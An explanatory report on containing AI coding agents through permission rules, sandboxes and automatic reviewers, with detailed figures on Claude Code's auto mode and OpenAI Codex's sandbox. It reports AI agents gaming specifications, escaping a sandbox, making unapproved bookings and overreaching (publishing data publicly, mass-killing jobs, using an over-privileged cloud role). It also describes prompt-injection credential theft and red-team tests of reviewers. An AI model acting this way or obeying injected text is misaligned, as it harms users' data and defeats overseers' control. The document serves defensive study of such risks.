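# Containing risky capabilities of AI agents through configuration, sandboxing and default settings

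## What an AI agent can do and where its actions can be limited

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running a command, changing a file or sending a message. People use agents to write software, make bookings and manage cloud servers, often through their own accounts. An agent's mistake, such as deleting a folder, can take effect before anyone notices it, whereas a chatbot's mistake takes effect only when someone acts on the answer.

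Developers limit the damage that AI agents can do through repair and containment. A repair changes the model, the code or the design so that a fault disappears or becomes rarer. Containment leaves the model alone and limits what the agent can reach or do. The need for containment has grown as companies have given their agents more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that the company's engineers now routinely give Claude, its model, enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused to do a year earlier. Government agencies are more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk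 tasks.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The project is in one folder on her laptop, and the keys to her company's cloud account are in a file elsewhere on it. The agent needs access to the folder but not the keys, so its access to the keys can be blocked.

### From the instruction to the result

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. The developer's request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that carries out its tool calls and applies the permission rules. The harness builds a prompt from the request, a list of available tools, the name of the current folder and some standing instructions.

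The first place to limit an agent's actions is its list of tools. Removing an email tool, for example, stops the agent from sending email that way. This limit is much weaker if the agent has a shell, a tool that runs typed commands, because those commands can do the work of many missing tools. Standing instructions are weaker still. An instruction to leave credentials alone may well work, but Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, a guide for users of Microsoft's code editor, says that instructions "guide behavior, but aren't enforcement".

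The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call. In the example, it requests a run of the test suite. This request is only text, so nothing on the laptop has changed yet.

The harness can now check the call. A permission rule may allow it, refuse it or refer it to the developer through a permission prompt, which asks her to allow or refuse this one action. Prompts work as long as people read them. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts, is common enough that Anthropic's users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Some products therefore use an automatic reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks actions in place of the user. Rules, users and reviewers all have to decide before the command runs, largely from its text. A command to run the tests looks harmless, but a test suite is code and could contain a line that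 opens the credential file.

Once the command starts, the operating system can limit it directly. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or other software restricts a program's use of files, the network and processes. Anthropic notes in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that the sandbox's restrictions apply even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests. They also cover any programs the command starts. If the sandbox forbids access to the credential file, the stray line in the test suite still runs, but its attempt to read the keys fails.

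A proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, can also limit traffic leaving the laptop by checking each destination against an allowlist, a list of the only destinations, commands or files that the agent may use. The proxy can hold secrets too, such as the key to a service. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends that the agent send its request without the key and that the proxy add it on the way out, so that the agent can use the service without seeing the key.

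The harness then appends the output of the test run to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of such calls, according to Bolin. Every result can bring outside text into the prompt, so a harness can inspect results before the model receives them. Anthropic prefers to inspect them live, despite the delay, because logs are little help later. Once a poisoned result has led the agent to send data out, the log shows a successful, authorised call.

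When the model stops requesting tools, it writes a closing message, and the developer reviews the changed files and can still reject a bad edit. The Visual Studio Code guide warns that restoring the files will not undo a network request or a deployment. This review therefore protects the project much better than it protects the keys.

### Users, models and attackers

Anthropic's engineers sort the dangers by where they begin: with the user, with the model or with an outsider.

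Users cause harm through malice or carelessness. The developer might tell the agent to skip a check that annoys her, or approve a destructive command she does not understand. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a malicious case in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access across the file system, so it deletes the logs.

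Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. An agent told to make a test pass might delete the test. The agencies call this kind of shortcut specification gaming, and give the example of an agent that disables security updates because reboots would reduce a server's uptime. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a real case reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid, and that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

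Outside attackers can use conventional hacking against the harness or the proxy. They can also use prompt injection, which is text, often in a file or web page, that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. In the example, the text might be in the documentation of a code library that the agent opens while looking for the bug. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why this is so hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older attack, a database runs text from a web form as a command, and programmers can stop it by keeping commands and data apart. A language model does not separate them. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from everything in the prompt, and both the developer's request and the library's documentation reach it as tokens. David C expects prompt injection to remain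 a residual risk, meaning one that is left once a control is in place.

Real incidents can mix these sources. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not have caught this, because the attacker's instructions came through a careless user and the model did what that user had apparently asked. A file limit around the credentials or a network limit on the upload would have stopped the theft. Either limit would also work if the instructions came from a poisoned library or if the model attempted the theft on its own, because neither depends on knowing why the agent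 made the attempt.

### Likelihood and damage

The risk of running an agent depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm one failure can do. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with its access. David C suggests estimating it for an agent with tools by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. The developer's agent runs unconfined on her laptop, so its worst case includes damage to the company's cloud account.

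A hypothetical example shows why the two parts need separate treatment. If the company runs 500 tasks a day and one in 10,000 ends with stolen credentials, it can expect a theft about every 20 days. Training that makes the failure ten times rarer would lengthen the interval to 200 days, but each theft would still expose the cloud account. If the company instead confines each agent to its project folder and keeps the keys out of reach, the model will go wrong as often as before, but the damage will usually be limited to the project.

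Training greatly lowers the likelihood that a prompt injection succeeds. Anthropic cites a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, in which prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. The figure rose to 5–6% after 100 attempts, with the attacker adapting each time. The higher rate applies to an attacker who can plant text in many places or keep trying.

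Training mainly changes what a model tends to do, while containment mainly limits the harm that can follow when the model acts badly anyway. Their effects overlap. Containment can make a particular harm impossible, for example by withholding the credentials it requires, and a model trained to stop at the first sign of trouble does less damage. Containment also makes an agent less useful. An agent without access to a cloud account cannot fix a test that depends on it, so someone has to decide whether the convenience of access is worth the greater damage the agent could do.

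### Rules, sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Limits on an agent's actions differ in what enforces them. Many rely on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which handles every program's requests to open a file, use the network or start another program.

| Control | What enforces it | What it shares with the host computer | Where it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission rule | The harness, before a tool call runs | Everything the user can reach, unless another limit applies | The command does more than its text suggests |
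| Operating-system sandbox | The host's kernel, while the process runs | The kernel, plus the files and connections that the settings leave open | A kernel flaw, or a tool that runs outside the sandbox |
| Container | The host's kernel, which gives the container its own view of files, processes and network | Normally the kernel, plus any folders the user connects to it | A kernel flaw, or a careless setup |
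| Virtual machine | A hypervisor, the software that runs simulated computers, with support from the processor | The physical hardware, plus any folders the user connects to it | A flaw in the hypervisor or in its simulated devices |

A container isolates programs but normally shares the host's kernel, while a virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The difference matters most when hostile code tries to break out. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* notes that attackers have escaped from containers through kernel flaws. To escape from a virtual machine, they have to defeat isolation that the hardware helps enforce. Anthropic cautions, however, that virtual machines are not automatically safer than every alternative, because their security depends heavily on the quality of the hypervisor.

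Stronger isolation usually reduces speed or takes more effort. gVisor is a layer that sits between a container and the kernel and handles most of the container's requests itself. It adds almost no time to pure computation, but it roughly doubles the time of simple requests to the kernel and can slow programs that constantly open and close files by a factor of 10 to 200. Virtual machines have become lighter, and Firecracker, a stripped-down design, starts one in under an eighth of a second. A sandbox on the developer's laptop may be enough for her test, but a company that runs strangers' code on shared servers has better reason to use separate kernels.

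A strong sandbox is less useful if parts of the agent run outside it. The sandbox built into Claude Code covers shell commands and the programs they start, but the agent's own file-reading tool follows permission rules instead. A sandbox setting that hides the credential file from the test suite therefore does not hide it from the file-reading tool. Bolin describes a similar gap in Codex, where the sandbox covers the shell tool but not tools from outside servers that the user has connected. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running the whole agent process inside a container, a virtual machine or an equivalent sandbox when it runs unattended with the prompts switched off.

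### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox should limit file access and network access together, because neither limit is enough alone. If the sandbox stops the test suite from changing anything outside the project folder but leaves the network open, the suite can still read the cloud keys and send them away. If the sandbox closes the network but leaves the files open, a command can alter a start-up script or the agent's own settings, and the next program that loads them may run outside the sandbox with a network connection.

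Products that offer both file and network restrictions do not necessarily turn on both, so the way a developer's keys could leak with the sandbox on differs between products. In the Visual Studio Code editor, turning on the sandbox does not block outgoing connections by default, so the developer has to restrict the network separately. Claude Code's sandbox starts with no approved domains but, as of October 2026, lets commands read almost all files on the computer, including credential files, unless the user names the files to protect.

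Even with both limits in place, data can leak in two ways. The agent can send data to any destination on the allowlist, so allowing a file-sharing site also allows uploads to it. Whatever the agent reads also goes to the company that hosts the model, so if the agent opens the credential file, the keys are sent in the next prompt.

### Defaults, mitigations and repairs

An optional limit protects only the people who find it and switch it on. The developer in the example wanted a test fixed and may never open the settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If she turns it on but a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. Administrators can change both defaults for a whole organisation, but a developer working alone has to know that the settings exist.

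The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies call a product "secure by default" if it is safe to use with little or no configuration and includes its security features at no extra charge. The aim is to move the work of staying secure from the customer to the manufacturer, who understands the product better and can do the work once for everybody. Defaults also have to leave ordinary work possible, because strict ones can backfire. If a sandbox breaks a developer's test suite every morning, she will probably soon turn it off and lose its protection.

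Changing a setting is also the quickest response to a newly discovered flaw. If a researcher finds that the harness misreads certain commands and lets them past a permission rule, the vendor might disable the shell tool that afternoon. This would prevent attackers from using the flaw, but also the developer's agent from running her tests. The mitigation is temporary, and the flaw remains until the vendor corrects the code. According to NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, a 2022 manual from the US standards institute, only a patch, an update or an upgrade can completely eliminate a software vulnerability without removing functionality. NIST tells organisations to replace emergency mitigations with permanent fixes, and to schedule both the patch and the removal of the mitigation.

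Other limits should be permanent. For systems that cannot be patched, NIST recommends long-term isolation, with regular checks that the isolation is still sufficient. If David C is right that current models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, agents also have a weakness that cannot be fully patched. Further training is a partial repair that makes successful attacks rarer but does not eliminate them. The developer can re-enable her shell tool once the vendor has fixed the harness, but she should keep the file limit that protects her cloud keys. If a system cannot tolerate any remaining risk, David C advises that it may be a poor use for a language model.

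## Claude Code: from asking the user to an automatic reviewer

Claude Code runs in a terminal or a code editor, usually on the user's computer and with the user's access. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default before each file edit or shell command. It now starts most sessions in auto mode, in which an automatic reviewer makes most of those decisions. Anthropic defended the change with detailed figures on how people answer permission prompts. These are good evidence that the prompts protected few users. The evidence on the reviewer is more mixed. The reviewer's reliability depends a good deal on how clearly the user has said what the agent may touch.

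### How the default changed

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the launch announcement of 24 March, calls the old default "purposefully conservative". Claude Code stopped for approval so often that users couldn't start a large task and leave it running, so some developers turned off almost all the checks with a start-up option that skips permissions. Anthropic offered auto mode as a middle option. It was first available as a research preview that Team plan customers could switch on.

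Anthropic extended auto mode to its Pro plan for individuals in May, and Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) announced it for the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The mode became generally available on 10 July, but users still had to choose it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had already set a different default kept it, though Claude Code might prompt them once to switch. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

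The other plans followed about seven weeks later. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions from version 2.1.283. Judging by the dates in Anthropic's release notes, that version came out at the end of September or the start of October. On 22 October the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would start new sessions in auto mode from the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

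Some sessions still start in the old mode, which asks the user for permission. Since 16 October, these have included sessions that a script starts without specifying a mode, if they run through another company's cloud, on a fresh installation or with telemetry off. Administrators can also set a different default for their organisation or remove auto mode.

### Rules and permission modes

Users and administrators can write allow, ask and deny rules for particular actions. The developer with the failing test could allow the command that runs her tests, require approval before Claude Code pushes anything to the shared repository, and deny recursive deletes.

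Deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips the other checks. In auto mode, the harness applies deny rules and explicit ask rules before it calls the reviewer, so the reviewer cannot override them. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes the reviewer as "a second gate" that runs after the permission system.

The permission mode settles what happens to actions that no rule covers.

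| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Where Anthropic suggests using it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | File reads inside the working folders and some other actions that need no approval | Sensitive work and unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Reads, file edits and common file commands | Code that the user is reviewing anyway |
| Plan | Reads, plus commands that the reviewer approves if auto mode is available | Exploring a project before changing it |
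| Auto | Everything, subject to the reviewer's checks | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Reads inside the working folders and actions approved in advance; the harness refuses the rest | Scripts and automated test systems |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines only |

Manual mode is the old default. The skip option turns on bypass permissions mode, in which Claude Code still asks by default before running a command it recognises as deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. A project's own settings file cannot start a session in auto or bypass mode, so downloaded code cannot loosen the permission checks this way.

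### How people answered the prompts

Users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier report, and 97% according to the August announcement. Neither rate alone proves that users were careless, because an attentive user would also approve 97 of every 100 requests if those 97 were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands.

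Users' responses to plans give better evidence of approval fatigue. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two decisions differ, since someone may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach. Still, the gap shows that the same users do object when a question is about the work and comes up only occasionally.

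Many users had also switched off part of the protection by hand. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for shell commands. The share allowing any shell command was 5%, and a further 43% had rules that let an interpreter such as Python run anything. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so unrestricted use of one is close to permission to do anything the user can do. The share of users with handwritten rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

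About 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, so the default of asking the user did not apply to them. Anthropic warns that bypass mode should be used only in isolated environments, but the announcement does not report how many of these sessions ran in one.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published alongside the August announcement, describes the same pressure at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. Nuro's engineers hated the permission prompts, but its security and legal staff considered skipping them too dangerous to allow. One engineer had started building his own reviewer, which sent each pending action to a small model, approved the routine 90% automatically and passed anything sensitive to a person over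 Slack.

The right comparison for auto mode depends on these habits. When a session enters auto mode, the harness suspends the broadest allow rules, including those for interpreters, until the session leaves that mode. A user with such a rule therefore gets more checking in auto mode than in Manual, while one who has none and reads every command gets less human scrutiny.

### How the reviewer decides

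Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which most of the agent's actions never reach the reviewer. When the developer asks Claude Code to fix her test, it can search the project and edit its source files without a review, because reading changes nothing and version control can restore an edited file. Certain protected files, such as the agent's own configuration, are exceptions.

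The file with her cloud keys is outside the project. The first time the agent's file tools try to read anything outside the project, Claude Code asks her whether to keep allowing such reads. If she agrees, it doesn't ask again for later reads. If she refuses permanently, the file tools reject them in every later session.

Shell commands, web requests, calls to connected services and file changes outside the project can go to the reviewer. Since 23 September this has included read-only commands and commands inside the sandbox, but only when the reviewer runs on Anthropic's servers.

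The reviewer is a separate call to a Claude model and works in two stages. In the first, the model outputs a single token meaning either block or allow, and it is instructed to block if in doubt. If the model allows the action, the harness runs it immediately. If the model blocks it, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it gives a verdict. Only flagged actions incur the delay and cost of the second stage. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer at launch and had moved to Sonnet 5 by September.

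The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also withholds the results of tool calls, because they can contain hostile text from files and web pages. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on a set of real overeager actions, where the agent went further to finish a task than the user would have approved.

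Without tool results, the reviewer lacks some of the information it needs to judge the agent's actions. If the agent cancels a computing job by its number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the number came from a query or the agent made it up. Anthropic has filled some of these gaps by having the harness collect facts itself. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, for example, the harness checks the state of the repository and shows the reviewer what would be lost. A separate scanner inspects tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if the text looks like a prompt injection.

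For each action, the reviewer has to decide what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to force-push a particular branch authorises the agent to overwrite that branch's shared history, but a general request to clean up the repository does not. By default, the reviewer trusts only the working folder and the online repositories already linked to it. Its standard block rules cover many actions, including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to access rights and the disabling of security checks.

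The user can lift most of these blocks by specifically asking for the action. Sending private data or secrets to an outside destination is subject to a hard block, which no request can lift. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard blocks, and a project's settings cannot loosen the reviewer's rules.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a developer types "don't push until I review", the automatic reviewer blocks pushes until she lifts the limit. But Claude Code may drop her message when it condenses a long conversation to save space, and the limit then no longer applies. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when a limit must be guaranteed.

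### When control returns to the user

When the harness blocks an action, the session normally continues. The agent is told about the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. An occasional mistaken block is tolerable on a long task because the agent usually needs only one retry.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total. The user can also open a list of recently denied actions and retry one with manual approval.

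When Claude Code runs from a script, there is no user to ask. Originally, such a run ended when it reached the limit. According to the September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working.

The harness also denies an action if the reviewer fails to return a verdict. In November Anthropic introduced a similar safeguard for many sessions with telemetry switched off. If the server cannot check a call, Claude Code now asks the user or refuses the call instead of falling back on an older reviewer built into the program.

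### Error rates at launch

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions before the March release. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and was used to measure how often the reviewer would interrupt ordinary work. The second contained 52 real overeager actions, collected from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. For the third, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to exfiltrate sensitive data, many of them disguised.

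| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable by cutting mistaken blocks from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 harmless calls. However, the full reviewer misses roughly three times as many synthetic leaks as the first stage alone. If Anthropic had shipped only the stricter first stage, it would have blocked about one in twelve harmless calls, and people would soon have gone back to bypass mode.

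Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because those 52 actions came from real work. The rate corresponds to about nine misses, and with so small a sample, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions and found no change that did more good than harm.

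### The study with 1,053 testers

Whether a 17% miss rate is poor depends on how many of the same actions a person would have caught. Anthropic had no good estimate of this in March. For the August announcement, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. In each session, one permission prompt had its text replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

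The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
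| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the reviewer and the tester to approve would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the reviewer stopped alone. So keeping every user prompt in addition to the reviewer adds little, at least when users are as inattentive as these testers. A person who saw only a few prompts a day might do better.

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands later in long sessions. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but part of it may have occurred because testers who got through that many prompts were quicker and less careful from the start.

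The study may overstate the gap. Anthropic designed and published the study of its own product and had a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions. The testers worked on a staged task, with none of their own files or customers at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer on her own laptop, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The announcement also gives no rate of mistaken blocks for the study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The March figure of 0.4% makes such indiscriminate blocking unlikely, but it comes from different traffic.

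The choice of test command also matters, because a clearly dangerous command is easier for a reviewer to catch than an overeager step that arises from the task itself. Real work contains many such overeager steps.

Even allowing generously for all this, 13.6% is very low. If developers on their own projects caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers, they would still have approved more than half of them. The study supports a claim about typical users, not about specialists who read every command before touching a production database. Anthropic's staff framed it that way too. The developer Simon Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying, before the results came out, that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer".

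### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in actual use, based on sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The threshold for serious harm was 7 out of 10, a level Anthropic illustrates with the deletion of rows from a production database. Harmful actions at or above that level that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level.

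These percentages describe flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions are presumably much lower. The comparison is also weaker evidence than the study with testers, because auto mode was still optional in May and June and users chose their own mode. Early adopters may have worked on different projects or used newer models. The announcement does not give the number of sessions in each group. The result is consistent with the study but would not be sufficient evidence on its own.

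In three incidents inside Anthropic, for example, the reviewer blocked what Claude was trying to do. In the first, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the second, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone had asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. None of the incidents involved an attacker, and in each Claude was trying to complete an ordinary request.

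Anthropic paid two outside companies to test the reviewer against deliberate attacks. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the environment it was protecting, and Apollo repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The reviewer now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

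The second company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Almost all of this protection came from the models' own resistance, since on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in bypass mode. An automatic reviewer made a larger difference with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own reviewer. Trajectory had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

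### Tests on ambiguous requests

Researchers outside Anthropic have reported far higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation, carried out less than two weeks after the launch. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or branches. Each request made the goal clear but left something open, such as which items the agent could touch or how much damage a mistake would do. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each with a reference answer.

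Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope (95% confidence interval: 73.8% to 87.4%). The reviewer judged only 160 of the 253 actions, because auto mode does not send it every kind of action. Of those 160, it missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a "fundamentally different workload" and do not regard the two results as contradictory.

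A follow-up in November helps explain the result. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reran the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%), a difference that could easily be chance. Codex missed 93% of out-of-scope actions and Qwen Code missed 80%, compared with 54% for Claude Code.

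The researchers then examined whether the reviewers had enough information to recognize out-of-scope actions. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a human reviewer with the same information would also have had to guess.

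Yang and colleagues added a statement of the permitted scope to each request and resubmitted the same actions. Claude Code's reviewer made fewer errors, with misses falling from 67% to 8% and mistaken blocks from 42% to 2%. The statement also helped the agents choose their actions. When they repeated the whole tasks with it, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, and the share of tasks that Claude Code finished in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

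A stronger reviewing model missed fewer requests but mistakenly blocked many more authorised actions. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 5, misses on the original requests fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the new model refused to answer every time at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, mistaken blocks rose from 23 to 134.

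Claude Code's reviewer also gave inconsistent results, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the original 24 actions on three separate occasions with the same requests. A user therefore cannot assume that the reviewer will block an action today because it blocked the same action yesterday, which is another reason to put firm limits into deny rules.

The 81% figure is a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, because Ji and colleagues made the tasks ambiguous on purpose. The November test probably overstates the improvement, because the added statements came straight from the reference answers and were therefore complete and correct. A busy user's instructions will often be neither. Yang and colleagues tested the reviewer that runs inside Claude Code, but in September Anthropic had made a server-side version the default for Enterprise customers and API users. Nobody has published how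 often real requests leave the scope as open as these tasks did. Developers do write "clean up the old branches" without saying whose, and in such cases the reviewer offers much less protection than one would expect from the 89% in the tester study.

### Where a person or a sandbox is still needed

Anthropic says the error rates have to be compared with what the user was doing before. It described a 17% miss rate as a substantial improvement for someone who had switched off every check, but called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved each action. The August announcement still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

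Some of Anthropic's customers set similar limits. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. The Nuro engineer does the same when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Nuro's engineers also use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, and Gusto sends traffic to connected services through a proxy that has its own limits. Anthropic chose these customers, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of safety, but their precautions show which actions experienced users do not leave to the reviewer.

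Auto mode also lets Claude do more work unobserved. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. About 10% of Gusto's session records since mid-May included at least one block. A developer who would once have noticed the agent going wrong at the next prompt may now find out hours later, so the quality of the remaining limits matters more.

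Anthropic's advice on isolation has become less strict over the same period. In March it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By September its documentation listed no isolation requirement for auto mode and described a sandbox or container as an additional layer of defence. The same page warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

By default, the developer fixing her test now has the reviewer but no sandbox. The reviewer may well stop an obvious attempt to upload her cloud keys. But if a stray line in the test suite accesses the key file, the reviewer can base its decision only on the command to run the tests and the earlier conversation, so she still needs a sandbox that blocks access to the file.

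## OpenAI Codex: an operating-system sandbox on by default

When a developer runs OpenAI's Codex on her own computer with the default settings, the operating system restricts the commands that Codex runs. These commands can read files almost anywhere on the computer but cannot use the network. They can write only inside the workspace, which is the folder she started Codex in plus the computer's temporary folders.

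The default sandbox only partly protects the developer with the failing test. A stray line in her test suite could still read the file with her cloud keys, because Codex doesn't restrict reading, but it could not upload them. Her keys are therefore protected mostly by the network block, and OpenAI rebuilt the Windows version of the sandbox largely to enforce that block reliably.

*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes the current design, which limits file and network access on macOS, Linux and Windows. Bolin explains that OpenAI's approach to agent safety still rests on training and alignment, and that the sandbox is a further layer in the harness. Unlike an automatic reviewer, a sandbox does not need a model to judge each action correctly. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, considers this especially useful for people who run smaller or cheaper models,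 which make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection.

### What Codex can do and when it asks

In Codex, the sandbox mode limits what a command can do, and a separate setting determines when the user has to approve it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation page describes three common modes. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Workspace-write mode is the usual default for local work. The "danger-full-access" mode removes the limits on both files and the network.

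The approval policy determines when Codex stops to ask for approval. Under the "on-request" policy, it works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to leave it. Under "untrusted", it also asks before running any command it doesn't recognise as a safe read. Under "never", it doesn't ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* shows how the approval policy and sandbox setting combine.

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What Codex does without asking | What happens beyond that |
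| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace-write | On-request | Reads files, and edits and runs commands in the workspace | Codex asks before editing elsewhere or using the network |
| Workspace-write | Untrusted | Reads and edits files, and runs commands it recognises as safe | Codex asks before running other commands |
| Workspace-write | Never | Reads files, and edits and runs commands in the workspace | Codex does what it can within the limits |
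| Read-only | On-request | Reads files and answers questions | Codex asks before edits, commands and network use |
| Read-only | Never | Reads files | Codex can do nothing else |
| Full access | Never | Anything the user could do | No limits remain |

Because the settings are separate, the developer can turn off the approval prompts and keep the sandbox. With the sandbox set to workspace-write and approvals set to "never", Codex could work on her test overnight, and any command that tried to use the network would fail. Claude Code's bypass mode also turns off nearly all the prompts, but it doesn't add a sandbox.

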